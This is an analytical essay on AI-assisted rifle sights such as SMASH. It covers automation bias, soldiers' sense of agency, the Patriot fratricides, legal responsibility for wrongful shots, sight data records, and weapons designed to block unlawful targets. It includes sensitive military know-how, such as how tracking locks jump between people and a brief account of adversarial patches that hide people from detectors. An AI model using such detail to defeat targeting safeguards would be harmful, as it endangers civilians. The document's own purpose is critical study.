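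Turning off the cues may not immediately undo their effect. In the 2023 experiments reported in *Humans inherit artificial intelligence biases*, people classified images with help from a system that made consistent errors. In one experiment, they kept making the same errors after the researchers removed the help, and extended them to ambiguous images. The experiments used a screen task without weapons, but they suggest that soldiers should practise identifying people without the cues before training with them, so that they don't learn the software's mistakes.

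### Does the shot still feel like the shooter's own?

Psychologists call the feeling of causing an outcome the sense of agency. They can ask people about it directly, or infer it from how they judge time. When people cause a sound by pressing a key, they tend to judge the gap between the two as shorter than it was. If the gap seems longer, they probably feel less responsible for the sound.

Assistance can strengthen or weaken this feeling. In *Automation Technology and Sense of Control*, Berberian and colleagues (2012) had people supervise a simulated aircraft while a computer did varying amounts of the work. As automation increased, the gaps seemed longer and people reported less control. In an experiment by Wen, Yamashita and Asama (2015), people steered a dot to a destination with two keys. They felt more in control when the computer ignored their wrong keypresses, apparently because the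 dot went where they wanted.

Neither experiment involved a weapon, but a gated rifle resembles the dot task in that the shooter chooses the goal and the computer blocks attempts that would miss. If the comparison holds, soldiers who start hitting their targets would probably feel more in control than before. Software that proposes targets is closer to the aircraft task because it takes over part of the choice, so it might make soldiers feel less in control.

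People generally feel less agency when the result of an action comes later, and a gated rifle may fire seconds after the shooter pulls the trigger, at a moment the shooter can't exactly predict. Steering the crosshairs onto the mark might make up for some of that loss, because the shooter is still doing something that brings the shot about.

Soldiers' confidence that they are in control is weak evidence that they are. Someone whose shots keep landing may feel in full control while the software picks most of the targets. An army can survey soldiers to learn whether they like a new sight, but it should use other evidence to judge whether they are checking the targets the software picks.

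### Crews who had to approve the shot

Air-defence crews began working with machines that identify targets long before riflemen did, and the machines have contributed to some fatal mistakes. On 23 March 2003, during the invasion of Iraq, a US Patriot missile battery shot down a British Tornado that was returning to its base in Kuwait, killing both crew members. The Patriot's computer had classified the aircraft as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radar. On 2 April another Patriot shot down a US Navy F/A-18 and killed the pilot.

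The British inquiry into the Tornado found that the Patriot crew had about a minute to decide. The army had trained them to react quickly and trust the system, but had given them little practice at recognising false alarms. If they had waited, the computer would probably have reclassified the aircraft as its flight path changed. The Tornado's friend-or-foe equipment had probably failed, so the crew, like Kogler's shooters, took a missing reply as a sign of an enemy.

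Bode (2025), in *Emerging Norms around Military Applications of AI*, explains why a person in that position may have little real control. As air-defence systems took over detection, tracking and identification, operators went from controllers to supervisors. They may have nothing useful to do for long periods and then have to act within seconds. They find it hard to follow how the system reached its answer, and they are less aware of the wider situation because the machine has been handling it.

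Bode draws on *Meaning-less Human Control*, an earlier work with Tom Watts that examined the Patriot losses and three cases in which air defences shot down airliners, in 1988, 2014 and 2020. In Bode's account, a human still supervises or authorises the attack, but the speed and complexity of the work have weakened that person's control, and the approval can become a formality.

All five cases are disasters, so it is hard to tell from them how often human approval is only a formality. They leave out operators who correctly refused to fire, and nobody seems to have published a count of such refusals. The cases do show that required human approval can fail in the situation it is meant for, when the machine gives a wrong answer with high confidence.

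A rifleman in daylight can check a target much more easily than a Patriot crew, who see only a symbol on a screen. This advantage shrinks at night, when a box surrounds a warm shape a few hundred metres away and the unit's drill is to shoot fast. The training is the part of the Patriot case that carries over most easily to rifles. An army would repeat it by teaching soldiers to lock on as soon as a box appears and never showing them an incorrect box.

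### Does aiming help leave more attention for judgment?

Supporters of assisted weapons can reply that a soldier who spends less effort on aiming has more attention left for the person in the sight. A computer that works out the lead and times the shot could give the shooter time to notice that a man at a window is holding a telephone rather than a weapon.

The reply is plausible, but the experiments above hardly test it, because their aids helped people to find or identify targets, not to aim. Kogler's result is perhaps the closest to a test. The shooters carried out an extra step for each target without firing later or missing more enemies, so a little extra work didn't overload them. This doesn't show that easier aiming would have led them to look more closely.

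Soldiers who no longer have to work out how far ahead of a moving target to aim could also end up using that attention to follow the mark on the display. The benefit might differ between soldiers. An experienced shot, who aims almost without thinking, has less to gain than a signaller who rarely fires.

Armies may also use the attention that cues free up for other tasks. Chen and Terrence, working for the US Army, simulated a vehicle crew member working as both gunner and robot operator, with imperfect automatic cues to help find targets. If the cues make gunnery easy enough to combine with another job, a commander short of people will be tempted to combine them. The gunner would then have no more time for each target than before, and possibly less.

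A fairly simple experiment could settle much of this, since users of the SMASH sight can reportedly turn off the gate, the computer's control over the timing of the shot. Researchers could give soldiers the target boxes alone, the gate alone, both, or neither, and have them shoot at a mixture of armed and unarmed figures in good and bad light. If aiming help frees attention, soldiers with only the gate should fire at fewer unarmed figures than soldiers with an ordinary sight. If they fire at just as many, they will hit more of them, because the gate makes their shots more accurate.

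## Who answers for a wrongful shot?

When a soldier with an AI-assisted rifle kills a civilian by mistake, investigators can usually find out who fired, but courts will often be unable to convict anyone of a war crime. The main obstacle, which predates the technology, is that war crimes require a guilty state of mind, and someone who makes an honest mistake doesn't have one. The rifle's sight matters most when its software causes the mistake, or when nobody has taught the soldier what the software does.

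Take a single death. At dusk, a soldier's sight draws a box around a figure beside a wall. The soldier locks on and holds the trigger until the computer releases the shot, which kills a farmer. Suppose there are three possible causes:

- **Misjudgment.** The farmer was carrying a spade, and the soldier took it for a rifle.
- **Tracking error.** The soldier locked on to a real fighter. The farmer walked past, and the lock jumped to the farmer 0.3 seconds before the rifle fired.
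- **No training.** A commander had issued the sights without any instruction, and the soldier believed that the software boxed only enemies.

| | Misjudgment | Tracking error | No training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Soldier | No war crime if the mistake was honest; perhaps a national offence | Nothing, unless the soldier saw the lock move and could have let go | Probably no war crime |
| Commander | Usually nothing | Possible if the commander knew of earlier errors | Perhaps a disciplinary offence |
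| State | Responsible if the soldier could have checked better | Depends on whether it was a malfunction or a design failure | Probably responsible |
| Manufacturer | Probably nothing | The strongest case for a lawsuit | Possible if its warnings were poor |

### What a prosecutor must prove against the soldier

The Rome Statute, the treaty that created the International Criminal Court (ICC), makes it a war crime to intentionally direct an attack against civilians. Heller (2023), an international lawyer who has advised the court's prosecutor, distinguishes three guilty states of mind. People act with intent if they mean to commit the crime, with knowledge if they are virtually certain it will result, and recklessly if they know it could result and go ahead anyway. The statute generally requires intent and knowledge for everyone except commanders, though customary law sometimes accepts recklessness.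 In *Countering the “Humans vs. AWS” Narrative and the Inevitable Accountability Gaps*, Bo reads the law on attacking civilians more narrowly, as requiring direct intent.

A soldier who honestly mistakes a spade for a rifle has none of these states of mind. Heller gives the examples of a soldier who attacks an ambulance believing it is a tank, and one who shoots a child because a stuffed animal looks like a grenade. Neither has committed a war crime, even if the belief was grossly negligent.

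The box on the display makes this defence easier to believe, because the soldier can say the sight had picked out the figure. That suggests the soldier was sincere, but not that the soldier was careful. The defence is weaker if the soldier knew the boxes often surround civilians and fired without looking.

National law can punish some of this carelessness. English criminal law, which includes manslaughter by gross negligence, applies to British soldiers abroad. US military law covers dereliction of duty and killing through culpable negligence. National courts also matter more in practice than the ICC, which concentrates on the gravest cases and would be unlikely to take up a single mistaken shot. Neither the United States nor Israel has joined the court.

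Armies rarely prosecute mistakes made in combat, however. In 2015 a US aircraft attacked a Médecins Sans Frontières hospital in Kunduz, Afghanistan, killing 42 people. The US military disciplined 16 personnel but prosecuted none, because its investigators concluded that nobody had intended to attack a hospital.

The soldier in the tracking error is even further from having committed a crime, because the soldier aimed at a lawful target. Heller takes the same view of a bombardier when wind blows the bombs into a civilian area. If a person needs about half a second to notice a change and release the trigger, nobody could have stopped the soldier's shot.

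But if the soldier had noticed the lock jump three seconds before the shot and kept holding the trigger, the soldier would have been knowingly attacking the farmer. Bo expects that, as machines take over tasks and people supervise them, more prosecutions will depend on such failures to act. Heller points out that people who have already seen a weapon behave unpredictably can hardly plead ignorance if they go on using it.

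The untrained soldier made an honest mistake about what the box meant, so a charge that requires intent fails here as well. The commander who issued the sight seems more to blame.

### When is the commander responsible?

Justice in Conflict's *Algorithms, Automation and Accountability* (2025) traces the modern law of command responsibility to the 1945 trial of the Japanese general Tomoyuki Yamashita. Under the Rome Statute, military commanders can be guilty of crimes committed by forces under their effective control if they knew or should have known of the crimes and failed to prevent or punish them. "Should have known" is a negligence standard, so it is easier to prove than the state of mind required to convict the soldier.

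However, a commander can be responsible in this way only if a subordinate has committed a crime. If the soldier made an honest mistake, there was no crime for the commander to prevent. In the training case, this means that the less the soldier knew about the sight, the more believable an honest mistake becomes, and the safer the commander is from this charge.

Commanders could also face other charges. *Command Responsibility* (Miller, 2021) notes that Additional Protocol I requires commanders to make sure their subordinates know their legal obligations. A commander who hands out sights without explaining that the boxes can surround civilians has arguably not done enough, and a national court martial could treat that as dereliction of duty. A commander who knew that soldiers were shooting at every box, and still sent them into an inhabited village, might be reckless in their own right.

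Heller argues that a commander can be responsible for a crime even when it is unclear who did what. The argument relies on a 2006 ruling by trial judges at the war crimes tribunal for the former Yugoslavia. They held that prosecutors need not identify the perpetrators by name, provided they show that the perpetrators belonged to a group under the commander's control. The ruling would help prosecutors if several members of a squad had fired and nobody could tell whose shot was the wrongful one, but only if one of them had committed a crime.

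### What does the state owe?

A state is responsible for what its soldiers do on duty, even if they disobey orders. A claimant has to show that the state broke a rule, but not that any individual had a guilty mind. Pacholska (2022), in *Military Artificial Intelligence and the Principle of Distinction*, argues that the law of state responsibility therefore works fairly well for military AI.

It is unsettled whether an attacker who makes an honest and reasonable mistake breaks the rule of distinction. Some scholars think that any attack on civilians breaks it, whatever the attacker believed. Pacholska finds modest support for the opposite view in a 2005 award by the Eritrea-Ethiopia Claims Commission, a 2017 ruling by the High Court in London, and the official positions of Israel, New Zealand and the United States.

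A soldier charged with a war crime needs only an honest belief, even if it wasn't reasonable. If the soldier had time to look at the spade again and didn't, the state probably failed in its duty to verify the target, even though the soldier committed no war crime. The state's position is worse in the training case, because it sent someone into combat who didn't understand the equipment used to check targets.

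Pacholska distinguishes a simple mechanical malfunction, which usually excuses the state, from a design failure, which can make the state responsible if it should have found the problem in its weapons review. The tracking error, in which the lock jumps when two people cross, looks more like a design failure. Ehrlich's patent for the sight discusses ways to keep track of people whose paths cross, so a competent reviewer would probably think to test for this error.

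In practice, the farmer's family has few ways to enforce any of this. Claims between states depend on a government willing to bring them, and US law preserves the government's immunity from claims arising from wartime combat. Armies sometimes pay victims' families without admitting legal responsibility. Pacholska notes that states also pay in this way after obvious violations, so a payment doesn't show whether the attack was lawful.

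### Can the family sue the manufacturer?

American law gives makers of military equipment a defence that other manufacturers don't have. It comes from *Boyle v. United Technologies* (1988), a case about a Marine helicopter pilot who drowned after a crash. The pilot's father argued that the escape hatch should have opened inward, but the government's contract required it to open outward. The Supreme Court protected the manufacturer from such claims if three conditions are met:

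1. The government approved precise specifications.
2. The equipment conformed to them.
3. The supplier warned the government about the dangers they entailed.

The defence generally doesn't cover stock models or defects that the specifications didn't address. This is a problem for a company that sells much the same rifle sight to many armies. If the Pentagon specified how often the sight had to hit a drone, but not what the tracker should do when two people cross paths, the company would find it hard to argue that it was following the Pentagon's instructions.

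In April 2026 the US Supreme Court limited contractors' protection in a different kind of case, *Hencely v. Fluor Corp* (2026). A Taliban operative employed through Fluor, a military contractor, had built a bomb at Bagram Airfield in Afghanistan. A soldier permanently disabled by the bomb sued Fluor for negligent supervision. A lower court had blocked the suit because it arose from combat activities under military command. The justices revived it by six votes to three because the military had neither ordered nor authorised the alleged negligence.

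The majority compared Fluor's contract to one for an air conditioner in which the government specifies the cooling capacity but not the design. The manufacturer can meet that contract and still include a safety feature required by state law. The same reasoning could apply to a safer tracker. According to Bloomberg Law's *Battlefield Contractors Confront Risks After High Court Ruling* (2026), contractors are likely to reconsider how they price such risks.

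But *Hencely* was about supervising an employee, not designing a weapon, and the injured man was an American soldier. The majority also accepted that state law might have to give way if a lawsuit challenged the military's own decisions in battle. The company would argue that the decision to shoot was one of those decisions.

The manufacturer could cite *Koohi v. United States* (1992), in which a federal appeals court dismissed claims against makers of the Aegis air-defence system over the Iranian airliner that a US warship shot down in 1988. It is unclear how much of that reasoning survives *Hencely*. The family's best argument would be that the soldier had decided to shoot the fighter, so the switch to the farmer wasn't a military decision.

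The company's advertising could also count against it. Smart Shooter's brochure *SMASH 2000 PLUS* (2022) claims that the sight "ensures a first-round hit, day and night". In the tracking error, the first round hit someone the soldier had not chosen. The company's text for police forces goes further, promising that its products ensure that innocent civilians "are not accidentally getting hit". However, a court might give these claims little weight if the army had run its own tests of the sight and knew its limits.

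If the soldier mistook a spade for a rifle, there is hardly any claim against the company, because the sight worked as intended. In the training case, a claim would depend on what the manual said about the boxes and whether the army passed this on.

### Does the rifle create an accountability gap?

An accountability gap exists when no one can fairly be held responsible for a wrongful killing. *Mind the Gap*, a 2015 Human Rights Watch report, argued that fully autonomous weapons would create such gaps in both criminal and civil law. A machine can't form criminal intent, and the people who made or used it may not have foreseen what it would do.

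Heller accepts that machines will kill some civilians without anyone being punished, but doesn't think this justifies a ban. Human soldiers also kill civilians through accidents and honest mistakes, and the law doesn't punish them either. To justify a ban, critics must show that machines widen this gap in responsibility. Heller also thinks that having many people involved can make it easier to find someone responsible. An officer may not know that a weapon confuses police uniforms with military ones, but the programmer who tested it might.

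Bo's reply, published in a 2025 symposium in the *Harvard National Security Journal*, accepts that mistakes in war already go unpunished but denies that this is inevitable. It also argues that armies mostly combine people with machines, so it makes little sense to compare the errors of one with those of the other. Sometimes a person makes the final error only because earlier faults in the system made it almost unavoidable. There are also no good statistics on how often human soldiers attack the wrong target, so Heller's comparison is hard to make.

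Schwarz and Renic (2025), in *On the Pitfalls of Technophilic Reason*, also object to comparing humans with machines. Heller (2025), in *The Fetishization of “the Human” in the Critique of Autonomous Weapons*, answers that rejecting the comparison could mean rejecting weapons that kill fewer civilians. Heller accepts Bo's point that people and machines will often work together, but says only evidence can show whether a particular combination helps. People can trust machines too much or ignore their good advice.

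For a rifle, part of this evidence can take a simple form. Let p be the chance that a shot hits the person the soldier aims at, m the share of those people who are wrongly chosen civilians, and s the chance that a missed shot hits a bystander. If every hit kills, the expected number of civilian deaths per shot is:

pm + (1 − p)s

Raising p reduces this number only if s is greater than m, so better aim saves civilians only if a miss is more likely to hit a bystander than the soldier is to have chosen the wrong person. The table uses hit rates of 20% and 80% and assumes that soldiers wrongly choose a civilian 5% of the time.

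| Chance that a miss hits a bystander | Civilian deaths per 1,000 shots, ordinary sight | Civilian deaths per 1,000 shots, assisted sight |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 26 | 44 |
| 5% | 50 | 50 |
| 8% | 74 | 56 |

Most of these deaths would be accidents or honest mistakes, so few would lead to a conviction. By Heller's measure, the assisted rifle could therefore widen the gap on a quiet street and narrow it in a crowd.

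Because the table counts only single shots, it probably makes the assisted rifle look somewhat worse than it is. If soldiers kept firing until they hit, a wrongly chosen person would die with either sight, and the assisted rifle would be safer because fewer bullets would miss. But a first miss sometimes gives a civilian time to run or shout, and the soldier time to notice the mistake. Heller cites estimates that misidentification caused 50% to 70% of civilian casualties in recent American wars. Those estimates aren't specific to rifles, but they suggest that choosing the wrong target matters at least as much as stray shots.

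Heller has the better argument about the misjudged spade. The same soldier could have made the same mistake with an ordinary rifle, and the law would have treated it the same way. Finding a culprit among programmers, officers and operators is also much less difficult with an AI-assisted rifle, because somebody pulled the trigger.

The tracking error supports Bo's argument. Suppose the lock jumps to another person once in every 200 shots, and the army and the manufacturer both know this. No single soldier can be virtually certain that the next shot will go wrong, but over 1,000 shots the chance of at least one jump is about 99% (1 − 0.995^1000). The army and the manufacturer can therefore be nearly sure that it will happen to some soldier, yet nobody has the knowledge of a particular wrongful attack that a war crimes charge would normally require.

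Criminal courts have reason to be cautious about treating such statistics as knowledge, since a car maker also knows that some of its cars will kill people. That caution makes it more important that the state and the manufacturer can be made to pay compensation, but both currently have strong legal protections against claims. The rifle therefore creates only a small new gap in criminal law, but it widens an existing gap in compensation.

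### The moral crumple zone

Another worry is that the wrong person will take the blame. In *Moral Crumple Zones*, Elish (2019) uses the term for cases in which people blame the nearest human operator, who had limited control over an automated system. The name comes from the front of a car, which crumples in a crash to protect the driver. Blaming the operator similarly protects the technology's reputation.

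An Observer column reproduced on Memex gives as examples the operators at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant, the pilots of a crashed Air France airliner, and the safety driver in an Uber test car. In some aviation cases that Bo discusses, people held the pilot responsible even though control over the flight had shifted to automated systems.

Pulling the trigger exposes a shooter to this sort of blame. After the farmer's death, investigators first learn whose rifle fired the bullet. That person locked on, aimed and pulled the trigger, and each act looks like a decision to kill the person who died. The jump in the lock happened inside a computer, in less than a third of a second, and left no mark on the body or the bullet.

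Blaming the soldier is sometimes fair. The soldier who mistook the spade for a rifle could have looked again, and had as much control over that choice as any rifleman. Elish's term fits the tracking error much better, because the soldier could do nothing about it. It partly fits the training case, since the soldier relied on a false belief that the commander should have corrected, but even an untrained soldier can look at a person's hands.

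Although the soldier is protected against a war crimes conviction, the army can still end the soldier's career without proving intent, and newspapers can name the soldier. The farmer's death could therefore produce both a moral crumple zone and an accountability gap, if the soldier took the blame informally while nobody faced legal consequences.

Smart Shooter's marketing credits the computer with the timing of the shot and the soldier with the choice of target. Both claims can be true, but this division makes it easier to credit the computer when a shot goes well and blame the soldier when it kills the wrong person.

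Soldiers might also blame the machine unfairly. Someone who fired without looking could claim that the tracker's lock had jumped, and an investigator might have no way to check without a record of what the tracker did.

### Can the sight's own data settle it?

The sight has a camera and a computer, so it could in principle record much of what an investigator needs, but it is unclear how much the sights in service store. American Security Today's *Smart Fire Control System for Next-Gen Weapons* listed video recording and streaming to remote displays among the additional applications of SMASH. Soldier Systems' *SIG Range Day 20* said the sight picture can also be shared over military command networks. The current brochure for the SMASH 3000 describes links to such networks but lists neither a recorder nor a log of locks and shots.

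Ordinary video would be useful, but it wouldn't answer every question about the farmer's death.

| Record | What it could show |
|---|---|
| Time from the first box to the lock-on | How long the soldier had to check the target |
| The object the tracker followed in each frame | Whether the lock jumped |
| Times of the trigger pull and the discharge | Whether the soldier could have stopped the shot |
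| Software version and settings | Whether the manufacturer or the army had chosen a risky configuration |
| The picture with its boxes and marks | Roughly what the soldier saw |

The last of these is more reliable at night. In the SMASH 3000's night mode, the soldier looks at a video display, so a recording of that display would be close to what the soldier saw. By day the soldier looks through clear optics with marks projected onto them, so the camera may have recorded a hand or a spade more clearly, or less clearly, than the soldier could see it. Investigators who replay the shot in slow motion can easily forget that the soldier had only a second or two.

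There seems to be no public rule on how long armies must keep SMASH recordings or who may see them, and no public inquiry appears to have used one. Bo noted in the 2025 symposium that no court had yet prosecuted a war crime involving an AI-enabled targeting system. If the sight streams its picture over a command network, the army probably holds the recording, so the organisation under investigation would control the evidence. The army may also need the manufacturer to interpret the tracking data, and the manufacturer could be a defendant in a lawsuit over the same shot.

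Video from other cameras has already led to convictions. In 2013 a British court martial convicted a Royal Marine, Alexander Blackman, of murdering a wounded Taliban fighter in Afghanistan. A comrade's helmet camera had recorded the killing, but the prosecution depended largely on luck, because police had come across the footage on another marine's laptop. An appeal court later reduced Blackman's conviction to manslaughter.

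Blackman's words on the recording helped to show that the killing was deliberate. Camera footage would prove less in the farmer's case, where the dispute is about an honest mistake or a fault in the software. Investigators would need the tracker's data to clear a soldier whose lock really had jumped. If the army doesn't require the sight to save that data, they may have only the soldier's word.

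## Can the weapon be built to refuse unlawful shots?

Engineers can build a weapon that blocks some unlawful shots, and one company already sells a riot-control launcher that won't fire at a person's head. But a head is much easier to recognise than a civilian, and a rifle that blocked a lawful shot could get its user killed. It is probably better for the computer to stop helping when it detects something like a surrender, but still let the soldier fire without it.

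The firing gate on a SMASH rifle holds back shots that would miss, and much the same parts could be used to hold back shots that would hit a protected person or object.

### Keeping shots away from the head

On 3 February 2026 Smart Shooter received a US patent for a firearm that shoots only at the lower part of a person's body. In the first claim, reproduced in the patent site Gunclaims' *Systems and methods for restricting a firearm to less lethal shooting* (2026), the software locks on to a person, finds the top and bottom of the figure, and calculates its height. It then sets a "safety line" at or below a chosen percentage of that height. The weapon fires only if the projectile will land in a permitted region below the line.

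For a man 1.8 metres tall, a setting of 50% puts the line 90 centimetres above the ground, at about hip height. But if a wall hides the lowest metre of his body and the software takes the top of the wall as the bottom of the figure, the line rises to 1.4 metres, and the permitted region includes his stomach and much of his chest. A small child standing in front of him could also have their head level with his thighs, and the first claim doesn't mention checking for other people. Software that recognised hips and knees, and searched for bystanders, could avoid both problems.

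The company filed the application in February 2023, according to IPqwery's patent list, *Smart Shooter Ltd*. That was five months after the Israeli army installed the company's remote-controlled gun in Hebron, so crowd control is a likely purpose. Smart Shooter offers police "less-lethal applications" as software for its sights, but doesn't say whether the safety line is one of them.

The Smart ProtectoR-303T, a launcher from the Belgian gunmaker FN Herstal, protects only the target's head. It uses compressed air to fire 18 mm projectiles meant to hurt people without killing them. The Debrief's *This Breakthrough AI Smart Gun is Designed to Save Lives* cites a 2017 review that found projectiles of this general kind had caused at least 53 deaths and 300 permanent disabilities since 1990. Strikes to the head and neck caused most of the severe harm.

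When FN presented the idea in 2021, it planned for the software to sort parts of the body into areas the user may or may not shoot at, according to Al Defaiya's *FN Herstal Debuts its FN Smart ProtectoR™ at Milipol Paris* (2021). The launcher FN unveiled two years later has a simpler system that uses a camera to detect heads, including those with masks, caps or glasses, according to EDR Magazine's *FN Herstal details its FN Smart ProtectoR®-303T*. If the shooter aims at a head or too close to one, a red cross appears, a warning sounds and the trigger locks.

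FN Herstal's *FN SMART PROTECTOR®* gives a recognition delay of less than 100 milliseconds. The projectile's weight and energy imply a muzzle speed of about 88 metres per second, so it takes roughly 0.3 seconds to travel 25 metres. Someone who ducks at 1 metre per second just as the officer fires would lower their head by 30 centimetres in that time, possibly into the path of a shot aimed at the chest. The lock is therefore more reliable at preventing shots aimed at the head than shots that hit it because the person moved. FN reports that outside laboratories validated the design, but it gives no error rate.

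### Recognising who may not be shot

Galliott and Scholz (2018), in *Artificial Intelligence in Weapons*, proposed that weapons should recognise a short list of things they must not attack, including protected symbols such as the red cross, protected sites, and signs of surrender. A human would still choose the target, but a missile would abort the strike if its camera found a red cross on the roof.

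They contrast this "minimally-just" weapon with the roboticist Ronald Arkin's "ethical governor", software that would work out whether an attack complies with the laws of war and the rules of engagement. Such software would have to judge proportionality, which they think a machine is likely to get wrong. A short list of prohibitions needs much less interpretation, and they believe engineers could start testing it with existing technology.

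An Australian company built its targeting software, Athena AI, partly on this idea. The software looks for signs of surrender or injury, non-combatants and protected symbols. *A Method for Ethical AI in Defence* (Roberson, Bornstein and colleagues, 2022) says it alerts the operator that a person or object must not be targeted, but doesn't block the attack. The article gives no detection rates. The developers wrote a 70-page legal and ethical framework for the software and review it every six months.

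The lawyer Zaid Al-Ali would apply a similar restriction to ordinary guns. In Verfassungsblog's *Should Guns Be Able to Say No?* (2026), written after a school shooting in Tumbler Ridge, Canada, Al-Ali proposes "limited-target firearms", for civilian or military use, that can't fire at "blatantly illegal targets". Governments would first fund research and favour such guns when buying weapons. If the guns proved reliable, legislators could eventually require the feature in all new firearms.

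Al-Ali argues that the technology is within reach because precision-guided rifles and military fire control can already recognise and follow targets. This evidence is weaker than it seems, because those systems follow whatever a person has chosen, whether or not it is a lawful target. Mann's patent, *Firearm safety control system* (2024), describes a gun whose camera and AI classify the target and can disable the weapon, but a patent doesn't show that the classification works.

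*AI Can Stop Mass Shootings, and More* (Bringsjord, Govindarajulu and Giancola, 2021) proposes something more ambitious, software that reasons about whether a shot is ethical. In the first simulation, a program took less than a second to prove that a mass shooter's gun must lock. In the next, it took three seconds to prove that a police officer's gun must not lock, because shooting the attacker would save four other officers.

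The second proof uses the doctrine of double effect, under which an act with a bad effect can be permissible if the person intends only the good effect and doesn't use the bad one as a means to it, and if the act does enough good overall. Bringsjord and colleagues add that the person must wish the act weren't necessary.

To apply these conditions, the software needs information about the shooter's intent, which a camera on a gun can't capture. The simulations took that information as given, so they show that a computer can do the reasoning once it has the facts, but getting the facts is harder. Three seconds is also far too long for an officer under fire, although a faster computer could presumably fix that.

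### How many lawful shots would it block?

Wood (2025) recounts an objection from critics of autonomous weapons that machines can't recognise the subtle cues that separate civilians from combatants, or active fighters from those who are surrendering, wounded or unconscious. This weakness matters less in a weapon that can block a shot but can't fire on its own, because if it misses a cue, the soldier still decides whether to fire. But such a weapon can also block a lawful shot by mistake.

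Suppose the software recognises 60% of protected people and wrongly blocks 3% of lawful shots. The table shows the result for 1,000 attempted shots if the shooter cannot override the software.

| Attempted shots at protected people | Wrongful shots blocked | Lawful shots blocked |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 6 | 30 |
| 50 | 30 | 29 |
| 100 | 60 | 27 |

In the top row, five out of six blocks are mistakes. Soldiers in a careful unit would soon learn that a locked trigger usually means the software is wrong. In the bottom row, most blocks are correct, so the device helps most in units that choose their targets badly.

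Al-Ali accepts that the software will sometimes misclassify people, but replies that society already tolerates errors from self-driving cars because it expects fewer accidents overall. That is a reasonable standard, but nobody has published the numbers needed to apply it to a rifle. It also matters who bears the errors, because software that protects civilians could get a soldier killed by blocking a lawful shot.

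### Self-defence and the override

Al-Ali compares the limited-target firearm to automatic emergency braking, which stops a car when the driver fails to react. Unnecessary braking is usually a nuisance, and in many cars the driver can override it by steering or accelerating. A rifle that locks while a soldier is under fire is a much more serious problem. The two cases are comparable only if the soldier can override the lock just as quickly.

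FN's launcher has such an override, a bypass button that the officer can press at any time, for instance in self-defence. The camera records the scene and the state of the buttons for any later investigation. Someone determined to shoot a person in the head can still do so, but has to deliberately press the bypass first, and the recording would make it hard to call the shot an accident.

The camera works only between 5 and 25 metres, while the launcher can shoot from 0 to 50. An officer who wants the full range has to press the same bypass button, so an investigator can't assume that someone who pressed it meant to hit a head. Officers who routinely use the bypass for distance may also forget that it turns off the protection. Separate buttons for range and for self-defence would help.

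Al-Ali's article doesn't discuss an override, but it answers the related objection that attackers would find another weapon. Al-Ali replies that car owners use steering locks even though a determined thief can tow the car away. A soldier who panics and fires at a shadow is also unlikely to draw a pistol after the rifle recognises a child and locks. This is a good argument for a lock with an override, since panic, fatigue and carelessness probably cause many more wrongful shots than determination to kill civilians. But it assumes that the camera can recognise a child the soldier sees only as a shadow. Al-Ali goes too far in claiming that a physical block "entirely eliminates" negligent harm, because the block could stop only the cases the software recognises.

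Hackers could remove the restriction. Bringsjord and colleagues propose building it into hardware that nobody can alter. For guns from manufacturers that ignore the rules, they suggest AI that watches a city through the city's sensors and intercepts attackers on their way. That would mean monitoring everyone in the city, a far greater intrusion than a lock on a gun.

### Enemies who imitate protected signs

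If a rifle never fired at raised hands or a red cross, dishonest enemies could reliably use either one to protect themselves. A fighter could raise both hands to lock every such rifle in the street, then shoot.

Galliott and Scholz note that killing by such deception is already a war crime, and suggest checking suspicious red crosses with the Red Cross. Their weapon would respond only to a protected object or behaviour that the attack's planners didn't expect, so a strike could go ahead if commanders had already established that a marked building was not a real hospital. The weapon would log its decision for later review.

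This works better for a missile than for a rifle, because a missile strike has planners who can investigate the target beforehand. A rifleman usually finds, selects and shoots the target within seconds, so almost every raised hand is unexpected.

An enemy could also fool the software with patterns that people don't notice. Galliott and Scholz discuss an experiment in which researchers put marks on a stop sign that looked like wear, and a program read it as a speed-limit sign every time. Another team found that similar signs didn't fool a detector, which has to find the sign in the picture first. Galliott and Scholz took this as reassuring, but other researchers have since fooled detectors too, including with a printed patch that hid a person from the software. Galliott and Scholz propose publishing the code, which would help both engineers and enemies find such weaknesses.

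### Would soldiers stop judging for themselves?

Al-Ali also considers moral deskilling, the worry that automation weakens people's ability to make ethical decisions. Al-Ali replies that law already limits human choice where the right answer is obvious. For example, regulators require incompatible connectors for different medical gases so that nobody can give a patient carbon dioxide instead of oxygen. Targeting civilians is just as plainly wrong, so Al-Ali thinks we lose little by making it physically harder.

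This is persuasive for plain cases, because a soldier hardly needs practice at deciding whether to shoot a toddler, but less so for doubtful ones. If the trigger usually locks for civilians, a soldier may take an unlocked trigger as a sign that the person is a lawful target. At the detection rate in the table, the trigger would stay unlocked for 40% of protected people. The military police in Kogler's experiment made a similar mistake when they shot at targets that an aid had labelled "unknown".

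An army could reduce this risk by training soldiers on protected figures that the software misses. It could also tell them that the lock recognises only a few specific signs. Galliott and Scholz's short list would make this easier to explain than a general promise to block unlawful shots would.

### Would a leg-only mode lead to more shooting?

A mode that allowed only shots at the legs could save lives if it replaced shots at the chest. The Congressional Research Service similarly describes less-than-lethal weapons as possible alternatives to deadly force. But soldiers might also use the mode where they would otherwise have waited, shouted or moved back.

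If a shot at the legs were one-fifth as likely to kill, deaths would fall as long as soldiers fired less than five times as often. Injuries would rise with almost any increase in shooting, since a hit in either place usually injures someone. An ordinary bullet fired at the legs can also still kill by cutting a major artery in the thigh. The patent's claim refers only to a "projectile", which could be a bullet or a sponge round.

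The remote-controlled turrets in the West Bank provide a little evidence about how often soldiers fire. Hussein al Muzyeen, a shopkeeper in the Al Arub camp, told the Los Angeles Times that residents don't open their windows or doors because of the gas. His account suggests that soldiers fire often, but it doesn't show whether they fire more often than they did before the turrets were installed.

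A leg-only mode would probably increase shooting at protests, where soldiers have other options and may come to see the mode as harmless. It seems less likely to increase shooting in a confrontation with an armed man, where officers would have fired anyway and may not want to risk a shot at the legs. An army could limit the effect by requiring the same justification for the leg-only mode as for the normal one, and by publishing how often soldiers use each.

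### Withdrawing help without blocking the shot

Most of these objections are much weaker if the computer controls only its own assistance. Suppose a fighter raises both hands while the computer is holding a shot. The software could drop the lock-on and cancel the shot, but leave the rifle ready to fire normally. If the surrender is false, the soldier can pull the trigger again at once. A mistaken cancellation would briefly delay the soldier's shot and make it less accurate, but it wouldn't leave the soldier defenceless, as a mistaken trigger lock could.

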